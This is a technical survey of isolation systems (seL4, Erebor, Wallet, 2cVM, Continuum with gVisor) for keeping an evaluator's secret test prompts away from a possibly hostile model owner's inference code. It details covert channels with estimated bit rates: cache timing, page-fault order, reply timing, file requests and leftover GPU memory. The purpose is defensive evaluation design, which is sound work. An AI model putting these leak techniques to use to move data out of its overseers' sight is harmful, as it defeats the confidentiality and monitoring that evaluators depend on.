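1. The machine loads seL4 and IceCap's trusted services, then starts the host.
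2. A customer sends a description of the isolate's starting state, which reaches a trusted service by way of the host.
3. That service takes the memory and processor time it needs from resources that the host cannot reach.
4. A program on the host supplies the isolate with a virtual network card and other devices. The isolate shouldn't trust this program, so it has to encrypt whatever it sends.

The trusted code is about 40,000 lines, including seL4. The rest is mostly services written in Rust, a language whose compiler prevents many memory errors. These services have no correctness proof, but seL4 isolates them from each other.

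Brossard and colleagues compared IceCap with Firecracker, Amazon's small open-source program for running virtual machines on Linux:

| Measurement | Firecracker | IceCap |
|---|---|---|
| Computing inside the virtual machine | 582.65 events per second | 572.28 events per second |
| Data sent from the virtual machine to the host | 3.42 Gbit/s | 3.08 Gbit/s |
| Data sent from the host to the virtual machine | 3.14 Gbit/s | 3.18 Gbit/s |

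Computing in IceCap was about 1.8% slower than in Firecracker and about 2.2% slower than in an ordinary Linux program. Brossard and colleagues attribute this to switching through IceCap's trusted code each time the timer fires. They warn that IceCap and Firecracker handle virtual network cards too differently for a fair comparison of network speeds.

IceCap was a research prototype, and its attestation was a placeholder, so a remote evaluator could not have confirmed what was running. It also lacks the memory encryption of a hardware enclave, so an operator could attack it by attaching equipment to the memory chips. Brossard and colleagues suggest running isolates in the protected memory of Arm's TrustZone, a feature that divides a chip into a secure half and a normal half. Spinale's *seL4 + TrustZone* describes a version of the design in which seL4 controls both halves.

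IceCap protects an isolate from its host, but it doesn't stop code in the isolate from sending data out, since the host supplies the isolate's network connection. Veracruz adds that restriction by running the owner's program in WebAssembly inside the isolate. Putting a harness and a server in separate seL4 programs, as in the four-component example, could impose the same restriction on ordinary machine code.

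### Leaks through the cache

The strongest objection to seL4's confidentiality proof is that it leaves out time. A confined server and an accomplice could use the cache they share as follows:

1. The accomplice fills the cache with its own data.
2. The server runs. For each bit of a prompt, it reads memory that maps to one part of the cache if the bit is 1, and leaves that part alone if it is 0. Each read pushes out some of the accomplice's data.
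3. The accomplice reads its data again and times each access. A slow access means a 1 and a fast one means a 0.

No capability forbids any of this, because both programs touch only their own memory.

A common first-level cache holds 32 KB in 64 groups, called sets. If the server can signal one bit per set, it can send 64 bits each time it runs. With alternating slots of 10 milliseconds, the server runs 50 times a second and could send 3,200 bits a second. At that rate, 45 prompts of 100 characters would take about 11 seconds. The rate is an upper limit for such a simple scheme, and noise would make the actual rate lower.

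Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and colleagues replied in 2019 with time protection, a set of changes to seL4 that prevent programs from affecting each other's speed. They tested it on Arm and x86 processors. It has three parts:

1. The kernel divides the larger caches, so that each component has a share that no other component can touch.
2. It flushes the small caches and other state inside the processor core, which are too small to divide, whenever it switches components.
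3. It waits until a fixed time has passed before the next component starts. Flushing takes longer if the previous component has written a lot of data, so the length of the switch would otherwise become a signal.

The kernel can divide a large cache by choosing which memory pages each component gets, a technique called cache colouring. Suppose a 1 MB cache lets each address go in any of 16 places. Then 1 MB divided by 16 is 64 KB, or 16 pages of 4 KB, so memory pages fall into 16 groups, called colours. Pages of different colours never compete for the same part of the cache, so the kernel gives each component its own colours.

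Colouring divides main memory in the same proportions as the cache. If the server gets 12 of the 16 colours on a machine with 256 GB, it can use 192 GB, and the harness and drivers hold the other 64 GB, though they need little of it. The server also gets only three-quarters of the cache, which slows programs that depend on the cache. Switching adds less overhead. If the kernel switched every 10 milliseconds and allowed 0.1 milliseconds for each switch, switching would take about 1% of the time.

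### One-way buffers that leak backwards

Shared memory makes time protection harder. Sison considers a buffer meant to carry information only from a sender to a receiver. The receiver cannot write to the buffer, but when it reads some parts and not others, it changes which parts are in the cache. The sender can then time its own accesses to learn which parts the receiver read. A 4 KB page contains 64 separately cached blocks, so one page could carry up to 64 bits back each time.

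An evaluator might run into this when loading the weights through a read-only buffer shared by the network driver and the server. If the buffer stayed open, the server could use it to signal outwards while reading the prompts. The evaluator therefore has to revoke this temporary capability before the server reads the prompts, even if it only permits reading.

Sison reviews several remedies. Copying the data between separate buffers is slow, reserving cache colours for shared memory wastes space, and loading other data into the relevant part of the cache to clear it still leaves a leak. Sison's group is now working with an experimental RISC-V chip whose cache can be divided and cleared one section at a time.

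The group is also trying to prove that time protection works, starting with components that are not allowed to communicate at all. It originally planned to have the kernel's specification record every address the kernel touches on a component's behalf, and to prove that all of them belong to that component. This would have meant repairing many of seL4's existing proofs, but Sison reports that a change of approach has removed the main cause of the breakage. The work is unfinished and targets RISC-V, so a proof for the processors in today's GPU servers is some way off.

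Several cores make the problem worse, because flushing a cache when the kernel switches components doesn't protect against a program running at the same time on another core. *seL4 Research Update* (Heiser, 2022) explains that the multicore version of the kernel lets only one core in at a time, which also creates large timing channels between cores. The server could make many kernel calls to signal a 1 and none to signal a 0, while another program timed how long its own calls took.

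How much this matters depends on who can receive the server's signals. If the evaluator trusts the network driver and nobody else can run programs on the machine, nothing inside the machine will receive them. A small driver is easy to trust. Heiser describes a 569-line Ethernet driver for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. The Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775 lines. But time protection inside the enclave does not stop an owner who hosts the machine from watching the processor from outside.

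### A GPU driver with millions of lines

A driver for a modern GPU can run to millions of lines, and nobody has proved it correct. seL4 can confine the driver without that proof. In the four-component example, the GPU driver was in the same group as the server, so the evaluator had already assumed that it might be hostile.

The simplest arrangement is to put the whole serving stack (Linux, Nvidia's driver, Python and the owner's secret code) in one virtual machine. vLLM's processes could communicate through Linux sockets as usual. seL4 would give the virtual machine capabilities for the prompt buffer, the answer buffer and the GPU. The owner would hardly have to change anything. LionsOS already runs unmodified Linux drivers in virtual machines. Heiser gives the example of a shop payment terminal that runs a Linux graphics driver in a virtual machine but uses a small network driver written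 from scratch.

A bug in the GPU driver would then give the owner's code nothing it didn't already have. The millions of lines still matter in three ways:

- The driver controls a device that can reach main memory, so the evaluator depends on the IOMMU and on the unproved code that configures it.
- The evaluator can't rely on the virtual machine to clear the GPU's memory after a run, so the harness has to reset the GPU or have the machine switched off before anyone else uses it.
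- Linux and its drivers expect several cores and frequent interrupts, so the machine would break the assumptions of the confidentiality theorem even on a 64-bit Arm processor.

This setup protects well against direct copying through capabilities, a small kernel and the IOMMU, but the full theorem does not apply. Timing signals would still reach the harness, which could hide them from the network by sending its output at fixed times, as proposed for Ryoan. seL4 does not control what the owner's GPU kernels do to each other's data, a problem that Continuum, a later system, addresses.

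### AI-written proofs

Until recently, the effort required for a proof limited how much of a system could have one. Heiser puts the first seL4 proof at 11 person-years, not counting reusable tools. The usual figure including those tools is about 20. According to research that Heiser cites, the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification.

We can use this to estimate the effort needed to prove a GPU driver correct by the same methods. A driver with a million lines would be about 118 times the size of the C code in the first seL4 proof. If its specification grows in proportion, the effort would be about 118² ≈ 13,900 times as large, or some 150,000 person-years. Splitting the driver into 100 independent modules would, at best, cut this to 1,500 person-years. These numbers are very rough, but they show why seL4's designers kept drivers out of the kernel.

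AI has made proofs easier to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working on code compiled for RISC-V processors. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude turned existing tests into formal statements and proved that the test programs never fail with a memory error on any input of up to 64 MB. The proofs total about 180 million lines, including some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

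Similar work has reached the processors that inference servers use. Leip (2026) reports in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the security firms Zellic and V12 combined AI models with human experts to produce a proof about a complete Linux program for 64-bit x86. x86 instructions are harder to model than RISC-V instructions.

An evaluator doesn't have to trust the AI that writes a proof because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof. A model owner could therefore use its own AI to write proofs about its secret code, and the evaluator could rely on the checker to verify them. This would revive Necula's proof-carrying code, which Deflection's designers rejected because proofs of large programs are so big. AI makes the proofs easier to write, but they would still be big. At the ratio in the Anthropic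 project, a program with 10 million instructions would need over 300 million lines of proof, and the enclave would have to check them all.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifying what to prove and modeling the system. Anthropic's theorems concern memory errors, so a server could satisfy them and still send its owner every prompt. An evaluator needs a theorem about information flow, like Murray's. Such a theorem has to specify who may learn what and which hardware effects count.

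seL4's own bugs point to the same difficulty. Version 17.0.0, released in 2026, fixed problems in parts of the kernel that the proofs do not cover, and the seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of them. For an evaluator, the best use of cheaper proofs is probably to close such gaps around the secret code. The harness, the network driver and the code that configures the IOMMU are far smaller than a GPU driver. Heiser expects a proof of LionsOS, whose components mostly have fewer than 500 lines each, to be finished in 2027.

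## Erebor: confining a program inside a confidential virtual machine

seL4 confines programs well, but only on a machine that runs seL4. Most inference software expects Linux, and the 2026 Gemini tests ran it in a confidential virtual machine on Intel's TDX. Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Erebor*, keep that arrangement and remove the few powers that Linux would need to give a client's data away.

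They start from an online service whose provider rents a confidential virtual machine from a cloud company. The hardware keeps the cloud company out, but the provider chooses everything inside the machine, including the operating system. The client's data can then escape by three routes:

1. The operating system takes it, for example by reading the program's memory or by moving that memory to an area the host can read.
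2. The program sends it out openly, through a file or a network connection.
3. The program sends it out covertly, by varying the details or the frequency of requests that look harmless.

An evaluator faces all three if the model owner supplies the software for the machine.

### One-way protection: Veil and NestedSGX

AMD's SEV-SNP has four privilege levels inside a confidential virtual machine. Software at a higher level controls which memory the lower levels may use. *Veil* (Ahmad, Ou and colleagues, 2023) puts a small monitor at the top level and Linux at a lower one. A sensitive program can then run in an enclave that Linux cannot read, even if an attacker has taken over Linux. Veil's monitor and services total about 4,100 lines of code, and programs that use them run 2% to 64% slower.

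*The Road to Trust* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses the same privilege levels in NestedSGX, a system that imitates Intel's SGX on AMD processors. NestedSGX also stops an enclave from reading or damaging Linux's memory. But the enclave can still pass data to the ordinary part of its own application, and the paper leaves malicious code inside the enclave out of scope.

Both systems therefore block only the first route. If an owner's serving stack ran in a Veil enclave, Linux could not take the prompts, but the stack could still send them anywhere through Linux. *Cabin* (Mei, Xia and colleagues, 2024) instead protects the guest operating system from untrusted programs.

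Keeping prompts secret requires protection in both directions. *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation* (2025) describes a language-model service that combines several isolation mechanisms to provide this protection, and proposes replacing them with a single mechanism called Tyche.

Some cloud companies reserve AMD's top privilege level for their own software, so a customer cannot install a monitor there. Zhang and colleagues add that Veil and NestedSGX need changes to the cloud company's hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, but Wang and colleagues report that NestedSGX needs none. Each switch between privilege levels passes through the host, which can count the switches.

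### Taking instructions away from Linux

An operating-system kernel runs in a privileged processor mode, where it can use instructions unavailable to ordinary programs. Erebor runs its monitor in the same mode as the Linux kernel, but only the monitor can use the most dangerous instructions.

| Instruction | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Writing to control registers | Page tables, which determine the memory each program can reach, and basic hardware protections |
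| `wrmsr` | Where system calls lead, and further hardware protections |
| `stac` | Linux's temporary permission to read a program's memory |
| `lidt` | Where the processor goes when an interrupt or error occurs |
| `tdcall` | Sharing memory with devices, calling the host and requesting attestation reports |

Somebody first edits Linux's source code and replaces each of these instructions with a call to the monitor. The monitor checks the request and then carries it out. The evaluator doesn't have to trust whoever did the editing, because the machine starts in two stages:

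1. The machine loads only its firmware and the monitor, and the processor records their hashes for attestation.
2. The monitor scans the code of the Linux kernel byte by byte. It refuses to start Linux if any sequence of bytes would form one of the sensitive instructions.

Native Client had to prevent programs from running hidden instructions by jumping into the middle of harmless ones. Erebor's scan finds hidden instructions too, because it looks for forbidden byte sequences at every position. The scan therefore doesn't need a disassembler, which was the riskiest part of Deflection's checker.

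The monitor must also prevent Linux from regaining these instructions later. It stops Linux from changing Linux's own code and from running code in ordinary programs' memory. Linux can change page tables only through the monitor. Another hardware feature, protection keys, prevents Linux from accessing the monitor's memory.

Linux could also try to jump past the monitor's checks. Intel's processors can restrict computed jumps to marked places, and the monitor has only one such place, at the start of its entry code. The full design also protects return addresses, but the prototype omits this because Linux did not yet support it in the kernel.

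The owner's program needs no such scan, because it runs in the unprivileged mode. The owner can deliver ordinary machine code without a special compiler or added checks. The sandbox's private memory can also hold code that the program writes while running. Inference software that compiles parts of a model at start-up should therefore work, although Ryoan and Deflection forbid such compilation.

The program still needs an operating system, so Erebor provides a library operating system, a set of functions inside the sandbox that do the work Linux would normally do. This library is a modified version of Gramine, an open-source project that supports over 170 Linux system calls. The evaluator doesn't have to trust the library, since the monitor intercepts any request that leaves the sandbox. But Erebor turns every process in a sandbox into a thread in one shared memory space, so a server like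 vLLM, which uses separate processes, would need some changes.

### Confined and common memory

Each sandbox declares its memory in advance as one of two types. Confined memory holds the program, its working data and the client's data. The monitor maps this memory into only one sandbox, so neither Linux nor another sandbox can read it. The monitor also prevents devices from accessing it and Linux from moving it to disk.

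Common memory holds data that several sandboxes need, such as a database or a model. A sandbox can write to it during set-up, but the monitor makes it read-only once the client's data arrives. Otherwise, one sandbox could copy a prompt there for another to read.

Model weights suit common memory because they are large and inference never changes them. In the Llama test below, each sandbox needed 501 MB of confined memory and 4,096 MB of weights. Without sharing, eight sandboxes would need

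8 × (4,096 + 501) = 36,776 MB

With one copy of the weights, they need

4,096 + 8 × 501 = 8,104 MB

That is a saving of 78%. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure of 89.1% is the share of each sandbox's memory that the weights take up, 4,096 ÷ 4,597. The saving approaches this figure as the number of sandboxes grows. An evaluator who runs one sandbox saves nothing, but could run several to test prompts in parallel.

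### From set-up to clean-up

Zhang and colleagues adapted llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary processors. A request goes through these steps:

1. **Set-up.** The program loads its files and the model, reserves all its memory and starts all its threads. It has seen no client data, so it can still use Linux.
2. **Connection.** The client checks the attestation report and opens an encrypted connection that ends in the monitor. Only the monitor can request such a report, so Linux cannot impersonate it. An untrusted program passes the encrypted messages between the monitor and the network.
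3. **Delivery.** The monitor decrypts the prompt, puts it in confined memory and makes common memory read-only.
4. **Processing.** The monitor now kills the program if it makes a system call or calls the host. The one exception is a special request to receive input or return output, which the monitor handles itself. Temporary files stay in memory, as in Ryoan.
5. **Interruptions.** A timer or device can still interrupt the program. The monitor saves and hides the contents of the processor's registers before Linux handles the interruption.
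6. **Reply.** The program gives its answer to the monitor, which pads it to a fixed length and encrypts it.
7. **Clean-up.** When the client's session ends, the monitor overwrites the sandbox's memory with zeros.

Because system calls are banned, threads cannot have Linux wake them when another thread has finished. They have to keep checking instead, which wastes some processor time. Many programs also query the processor for the features it supports, and in a confidential virtual machine this involves the host. The monitor makes the query once and reuses the result.

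The adapted llama.cpp collects all its tokens and returns them as one answer, so the host cannot time individual tokens. Ryoan cites such timing as a reason to forbid streaming. The adaptation took only tens of lines of code.

Zhang and colleagues built only part of the route. Their prototype exchanges data with the sandbox through a Linux debugging feature instead of the encrypted network connection, so the measurements below do not include that connection's overhead.

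### Speed, memory and trusted code

The tests ran on a 2.1 GHz Intel server, in a confidential virtual machine with eight processor cores and 24 GB of memory. The last column gives the share of each sandbox's memory that is common memory, which is the most that sharing could save with many sandboxes.

| Service | Running time in Erebor | Confined memory | Common memory | Extra start-up time | Most that sharing can save |
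|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, translating and writing code | 52.9 s | 501 MB | 4,096 MB | 52.7% | 89% |
| Finding objects in 100 images | 19.6 s | 757 MB | 132 MB | 13.3% | 15% |
| 2.2 million searches of a drug database | 12.9 s | 814 MB | 400 MB | 28.5% | 33% |
| Ranking the members of a social network | 34.3 s | 1,340 MB | none | 36.8% | 0% |
| Searching a 20 MB log for intrusions | 38.9 s | 1,254 MB | none | 31.2% | 0% |

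The services ran 8.1% slower on average than in an ordinary confidential virtual machine. The slowdowns ranged from 4.5% to 13.2%, with the language model slowing down the most. About a third of the language model's slowdown came from the library operating system, because llama.cpp's threads often wait for each other. The model's size also caused many page faults, which occur when a program accesses a page of memory that is not yet in its page table.

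Each page fault leads to a change in a page table, and Linux has to call the monitor to make it. The change takes 1,345 processor cycles instead of 23. This also explains the longer start-up times, since a sandbox reserves all its memory in advance. The start-up delay occurs once per sandbox.

The monitor has fewer than 5,000 lines of code. Zhang and colleagues compare this with about 57,000 in the kernel of Gramine-TDX, which replaces Linux in a confidential virtual machine with a small operating system for a single application. But the evaluator also has to trust the machine's firmware. *Wallet* (Sabanic, Misono and colleagues, 2026) counts about 903,000 lines of firmware in an ordinary AMD confidential virtual machine. Erebor's new code is short enough to read in full, but most of the trusted computing base remains.

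Attestation would also be harder on clouds where the provider runs its own software at the virtual machine's highest privilege level, because the processor's report would describe that software instead of Erebor's monitor. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording the monitor's hash elsewhere, but have not built this.

### What a hostile model owner could break

Zhang and colleagues assume that the provider is "honest but curious", meaning that it gives correct answers but would like to collect clients' data and sell it. Like CHANCEL's designers, they expect clients to detect wrong answers by comparing providers. Clients can't do this for a unique model, so a hostile owner could give wrong answers unnoticed. The prompts would still stay confined, because the monitor blocks direct leaks whether or not the answers are honest.

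Timing is a much bigger problem because Erebor does not restrict when a program replies, so the code can send information through the timing of each reply. In the Ryoan example, unrestricted finishing times could leak about 15,900 bits over 1,000 requests. Unlike Ryoan, Erebor doesn't reset the program after each request, so the code can remember earlier prompts and spread a message over many replies. Zhang and colleagues suggest replying at fixed intervals, which would close this channel.

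Cache signals like those described for seL4 are harder to stop. In Erebor, they could be received by Linux itself, which has network access and may come from the owner. Zhang and colleagues treat such channels as out of scope but suggest partial defences, such as giving the sandbox its own processor cores.

Page faults on common memory could also leak secrets. Erebor prevents such leaks from confined memory by loading it in advance, but it doesn't do this for common memory because its contents are not secret. However, the order in which a program reads the weights in common memory can encode a secret. For each bit of a prompt, hidden code could read one of two pages of weights that it has not yet used. The choice is probably visible to Linux, which helps to supply the missing page.

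In the Llama test, the program caused about 1,800 page faults per second while running normally. If hidden code sent one bit with each fault, it could leak 45 prompts of 100 characters in 20 seconds. The leak would use 72,000 pages of 4 KB, about 290 MB of the 4 GB of weights, and would look much like ordinary loading.

An evaluator could reduce these risks by changing how the parties use Erebor:

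- **Choose the Linux version.** A public version of Linux, with no other programs from the owner, would leave nobody inside the machine to receive signals. The processor's hashes cover only the firmware and the monitor, so the monitor would also have to report Linux's hash.
- **Load all the weights first.** This would prevent page faults on the weights while the model reads the prompts. Linux could still read the page tables, in which the processor marks the pages a program has used, so the choice of Linux version would still matter.
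- **Send the whole test as one request.** With one padded reply at a fixed time, the finishing time would reveal nothing.

These changes would not protect the prompts from an owner who also hosts the machine, because the host can still observe the hardware from outside.

Erebor can confine only programs that run on CPUs, which limits its practical use whether or not the owner is hostile. It keeps a sandbox's confined memory away from all devices, so a GPU could not read the prompts. A program also controls a GPU through system calls, and the monitor would kill the program at its first system call. Erebor could therefore confine a small model on a CPU, but a frontier model needs GPU support like that of Continuum, a later system.

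Within that limit, Erebor provides a barrier outside the owner's process that covers every function in it. The Gemini tests had no such barrier. Google's unchecked functions could not have opened a network connection from an Erebor sandbox.

### Wallet: hiding functions from the operating system and each other

In serverless computing, customers run short functions on a cloud company's machines without managing a server. Wallet, a 2026 system by Sabanic and colleagues, runs many of these functions in one confidential virtual machine, each in a small isolated process called a "trustlet". Like Veil, Wallet uses AMD's privilege levels to run its monitor at a higher privilege level than Linux. The monitor also gives each trustlet its own page tables, so one function cannot read another's data.

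Wallet and Erebor have similar structures but different threat models. Sabanic and colleagues assume that users trust the function's provider and that functions don't leak data on purpose. A hostile model owner would break both assumptions, and two features of the design show how:

- **Encryption keys.** Users encrypt their requests with a key that belongs to the function's provider, who creates it and gives the private half to Wallet. An owner in that role could decrypt any prompts that it intercepted on the way to the machine. In Erebor, the connection ends in the monitor and the owner never has the key.
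- **Files.** A function can ask for files from outside its trustlet while it is running. Wallet checks that the files are genuine, but Linux sees the requests. Hidden code could ask for one approved file to signal a 0 and another to signal a 1.

Wallet has a feature that would help with confinement. It prepares a template process with the necessary software already loaded, then starts new trustlets as copies that share the template's memory until they change it. An evaluator could use a fresh copy for each prompt, so that no copy could retain data from an earlier prompt. Starting a copy takes about 10 milliseconds, so 1,000 prompts would add about ten seconds in total. Erebor could adopt the same method, with the weights in common memory.

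Sabanic and colleagues report that Wallet's trusted computing base is about 1.1 million lines of code, 4.3 times smaller than that of an ordinary confidential virtual machine. They also proved that its attestation protocol keeps keys and data secret if the hardware and cryptography work. The proof covers messages between the parties, so it doesn't rule out a function that leaks its input.

### 2cVM: hiding each party's code and data from the others

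*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, by Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, assumes that several organisations want to compute something together and that any of them may supply malicious code. This threat model is closer to an evaluation than Wallet's is. Each party's code runs as a separate WebAssembly component inside an AMD confidential virtual machine.

The parties first agree on a "Commitment Manifest", which lists the components, the data each may read, the connections between them and who receives each output. A trusted program in the machine locks the manifest and signs it with a key that the attestation report authenticates. Each party checks the signature before sending anything. Veracruz's policy file is similar, but 2cVM's manifest also sets out how components from different parties connect.

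For an evaluation, the manifest could allow the owner's component to exchange data only with a component written by the evaluator. WebAssembly's current component system lets only one component in a combined program access files, and that could be the evaluator's. The owner's component would then be unable to write files or load weights from them, so the owner would have to pack the weights into the component itself.

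Thijsman and colleagues state that 2cVM controls access, not information flow. It blocks connections that the manifest doesn't list, but doesn't check what a component sends over the listed ones. An owner's component could therefore hide a prompt in any output that the owner is allowed to receive. The researchers propose adding filters that check outputs before release. They also warn that malicious code could signal through delays, and leave defences against this to future work.

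The slowdown depends on how a program uses memory. Multiplying a matrix by a vector took about 6% longer than in an ordinary virtual machine, while adding rows to a database or looking them up took about twice as long. In a test that recognised handwritten digits, the slowdown was 14%. A version of this test compiled with faster, less strict arithmetic took 1.49 seconds in a confidential virtual machine, compared with 2.75 seconds for WebAssembly, whose fixed arithmetic rules don't allow those shortcuts.

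2cVM is also a prototype. It doesn't encrypt messages in transit or verify who sent them, so an evaluator could not yet use it with real test questions.

The table compares what each system hides, assuming that it works as designed.

| System | Hides the client's data from | Main ways the data can still reach the program's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Veil and NestedSGX | The host and the guest's Linux | The program can send it out |
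| Wallet | The host, Linux and other functions | The program can signal through file requests; its provider also holds the key to users' requests |
| 2cVM | The host and any component that the manifest doesn't connect to the data | Permitted outputs and timing |
| Erebor | The host, Linux, other sandboxes and the program's owner | Timing, caches and the order in which the program reads common memory |

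## Continuum: sandboxing a GPU inference server

Erebor can confine a program that nobody has reviewed only on a CPU, but frontier models need GPUs. Edgeless Systems (2024), a German security company, launched Continuum in March 2024 to run ordinary GPU inference servers, such as vLLM, for businesses with sensitive data, without anyone having to review the server first. An inference server usually arrives as a package whose source the user cannot verify, so Edgeless Systems warned that it might collect prompts and forward them to the service provider. Reviewing the code would not help for long, because inference software is complicated and changes often.

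Continuum runs the server in a sandbox inside a confidential virtual machine. According to Edgeless Systems, the server can communicate only with the GPU and with a program called the encryption proxy. A prompt travels as follows:

1. A program on the user's own computer checks the attestation of a central service, which has already checked the machines that run models. The program gives the service an encryption key, and the service passes the key to those machines.
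2. The user's program encrypts the prompt and sends it.
3. The encryption proxy, which runs on the model's machine but outside the sandbox, decrypts the prompt and forwards it to the server.
4. The server computes an answer on the GPU.
5. The proxy encrypts the answer and returns it.

Edgeless Systems left the inference code out of attestation, so an owner could update it between tests without new approval. The server needs little change. In a deployment example, vLLM serves the small model Mistral-7B, and a one-line configuration gives the package, the network ports and the number of GPUs. The 2026 Gemini tests had no such barrier around Google's unchecked functions.

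Edgeless Systems doesn't describe a reset between requests like the one in Ryoan. Hidden code could therefore put an evaluator's prompt into its answer to the owner's next request, unless the evaluator had sole use of the machine and shut it down after the test.

### How gVisor stands between a program and Linux

Linux can filter a program's system calls, but its kernel still handles the permitted ones, so a bug in one of them can give an attacker control of the whole machine. gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and Linux. Its main part, the Sentry, imitates Linux but runs as an ordinary process and is written in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors.

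When a program sandboxed by gVisor requests its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without passing the request to Linux. The Sentry does make system calls to handle other requests, but Linux allows it only a short list of calls, which normally excludes opening network connections. If the Sentry lacks a feature, the program cannot use it. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit the Sentry and then Linux, which share no code.

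This suits inference servers, whose processes communicate through sockets. The Sentry implements its own sockets, so vLLM's processes can exchange messages inside the sandbox while Continuum blocks the outside network.

gVisor would not protect prompts by itself. Its purpose is to protect the machine from the program, and by default a sandboxed program can make network connections, as gVisor's *Security Model* explains. Continuum adds the rule that blocks them. An evaluator would have to check this rule in the attested software, along with gVisor's code, which Edgeless Systems had adapted.

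### Whether the successor keeps the sandbox

Edgeless Systems has since replaced Continuum with a service called Privatemode, and the evidence on whether Privatemode still uses the sandbox conflicts. In *Apple Private Cloud Compute*, a post on the company's blog, Bittner reports that Privatemode runs third-party inference code in gVisor. But the post also describes Privatemode as older than Apple's system, which Apple announced in June 2024, when the product was still called Continuum. The text was probably written about Continuum and the name changed later. Another Edgeless Systems page still describes the sandbox under the old name.

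Meta's *Removing blockers to using generative AI in industries with sensitive data*, a 2025 case study of Privatemode, lists the parts of each machine as vLLM, the encryption proxy, an attestation program, and a program that loads the weights as read-only data and checks them for tampering. It doesn't mention a sandbox. In a launch post on Product Hunt, the founder of Edgeless Systems says that Privatemode uses Contrast, the company's system for running packaged programs in confidential virtual machines, and that the source code is available. Edgeless Systems' *Confidential AI* describes only encryption and attestation, which let users check the exact model and software before they send anything.

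Privatemode therefore probably no longer uses the sandbox. It needs one less because vLLM is open source and users can use attestation to identify the version. An evaluator cannot do that with secret inference code, so the sandboxed design suits an evaluation better than the current product.

### How GPU calls reach NVIDIA's driver

A program sets up its work on an NVIDIA GPU through *ioctl*, a general-purpose system call that carries commands in a format specific to one device. gVisor's security rules forbid passing such specialised calls through to Linux, since the Sentry should handle every request itself. GPU support in effect makes an exception, because the Sentry would otherwise need its own version of NVIDIA's driver. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023) sets out the steps:

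1. The server asks the GPU driver for something, such as a block of GPU memory.
2. The Sentry intercepts the call and refuses it if the developers have not added support for that command.
3. The Sentry copies the command's parameters, and any data they point to, into its own memory. The server can then no longer change them.
4. The Sentry sends the copy to NVIDIA's real driver, which runs inside the Linux kernel.
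5. The Sentry copies the driver's reply back to the server.

Step 4 is the largest remaining attack surface in Continuum. A complete substitute for Linux handles ordinary system calls from hidden code, but in a GPU call, hidden code can choose many of the parameters that reach the GPU driver. The driver has millions of lines of code and runs outside the sandbox with full control of the virtual machine. If hidden code could exploit a bug in the driver, it could take over Linux, read the proxy's keys and send the prompts out over the network.

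Such bugs are common. In 2023, gVisor's developers noted that NVIDIA published batches of driver flaws every three or four months, and they couldn't tell how many of these their filtering would block. Linux's filter on the Sentry doesn't help much, because it can check the type of command the Sentry sends but not the parameters stored in memory. *GKE Sandbox*, Google Cloud's documentation for a commercial service built on gVisor, states that the sandbox doesn't mitigate all NVIDIA driver vulnerabilities. On seL4, by contrast, the driver would hold capabilities only for the GPU and its own buffers.

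After set-up, the server needs few system calls to use the GPU. Most communication with the GPU goes through shared memory, which gVisor doesn't slow down (Perot, 2023, *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*). gVisor doesn't inspect this traffic either, so it has no control over what the owner's GPU kernels do. Its developers said they did not intend to provide extra isolation for GPU work.

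gVisor also has to keep up with the hardware, since NVIDIA doesn't promise to keep the format of its driver commands stable. In April 2025, gVisor supported five of NVIDIA's GPUs: the T4, L4, A100, A10G and H100.

### What an unread GPU kernel can reach

The driver gives each process its own GPU address space, and a GPU kernel can read and write anything in it. In a model server, this includes the weights, all the current prompts and the stored results of earlier ones. Reading the prompts gives an attacker nothing new, because the owner's CPU code also reads them and the evaluator already assumes that code is hostile. A GPU kernel adds a risk when it can reach somewhere the CPU code cannot.

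| Target | Can the GPU kernel reach it? | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and weights in the same process | Yes | Nothing |
| Another program's data on the same GPU | Normally not | The page tables that the driver sets up |
| Main memory | Only the parts that the GPU has access to | The driver, the IOMMU and the enclave hardware |
| Another GPU | Yes, if the process has linked the two | The driver |
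| The network | Not directly, but a network card may be able to read GPU memory | The driver and the sandbox |
| Data from an earlier run | Yes, if nobody has cleared it | The driver or a reset |

GPU kernels have no instruction for opening a network connection, and their results return to the sandboxed server, so the proxy still controls the obvious route for sending data out. Most of the other limits depend on the driver, and gVisor adds no hardware protection. A confidential virtual machine adds a barrier beyond the IOMMU because the processor normally blocks devices from the machine's private memory, so the machine exchanges data with the GPU through a shared area.

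Data left in GPU memory is an easily overlooked way to leak the test. CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs, doesn't clear the memory it allocates. Hidden code could store a test of a thousand 100-character prompts in 100 KB, about a millionth of an H100's 80 GB of memory. If the owner's next program could read that memory, it could recover the test, and the hidden code wouldn't need a network during the evaluation.

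In January 2024, Trail of Bits disclosed a real example of this risk, a flaw called LeftoverLocals. GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination failed to clear a small, fast type of memory between programs. On one AMD card, another program could recover about 181 MB of data for each query to a model with seven billion parameters, enough to reconstruct the model's answer. The researchers did not find the flaw in NVIDIA's GPUs.

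### What NVIDIA's confidential mode leaves to software

NVIDIA's confidential mode protects data from people outside the enclave. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a GPU in this mode decrypts data only in its own memory and turns off debugging and performance measurements. This keeps a cloud administrator from reading prompts out of the GPU. But the virtual machine has to decrypt the results to use them, and the secret inference code runs there too.

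NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is explicit about the limits. For a design in which the model provider supplies an encrypted virtual machine, its list of threats that the platform doesn't cover includes:

- a malicious system image from the model provider
- flaws in the inference code
- an application that logs the prompts
- side channels and physical attacks

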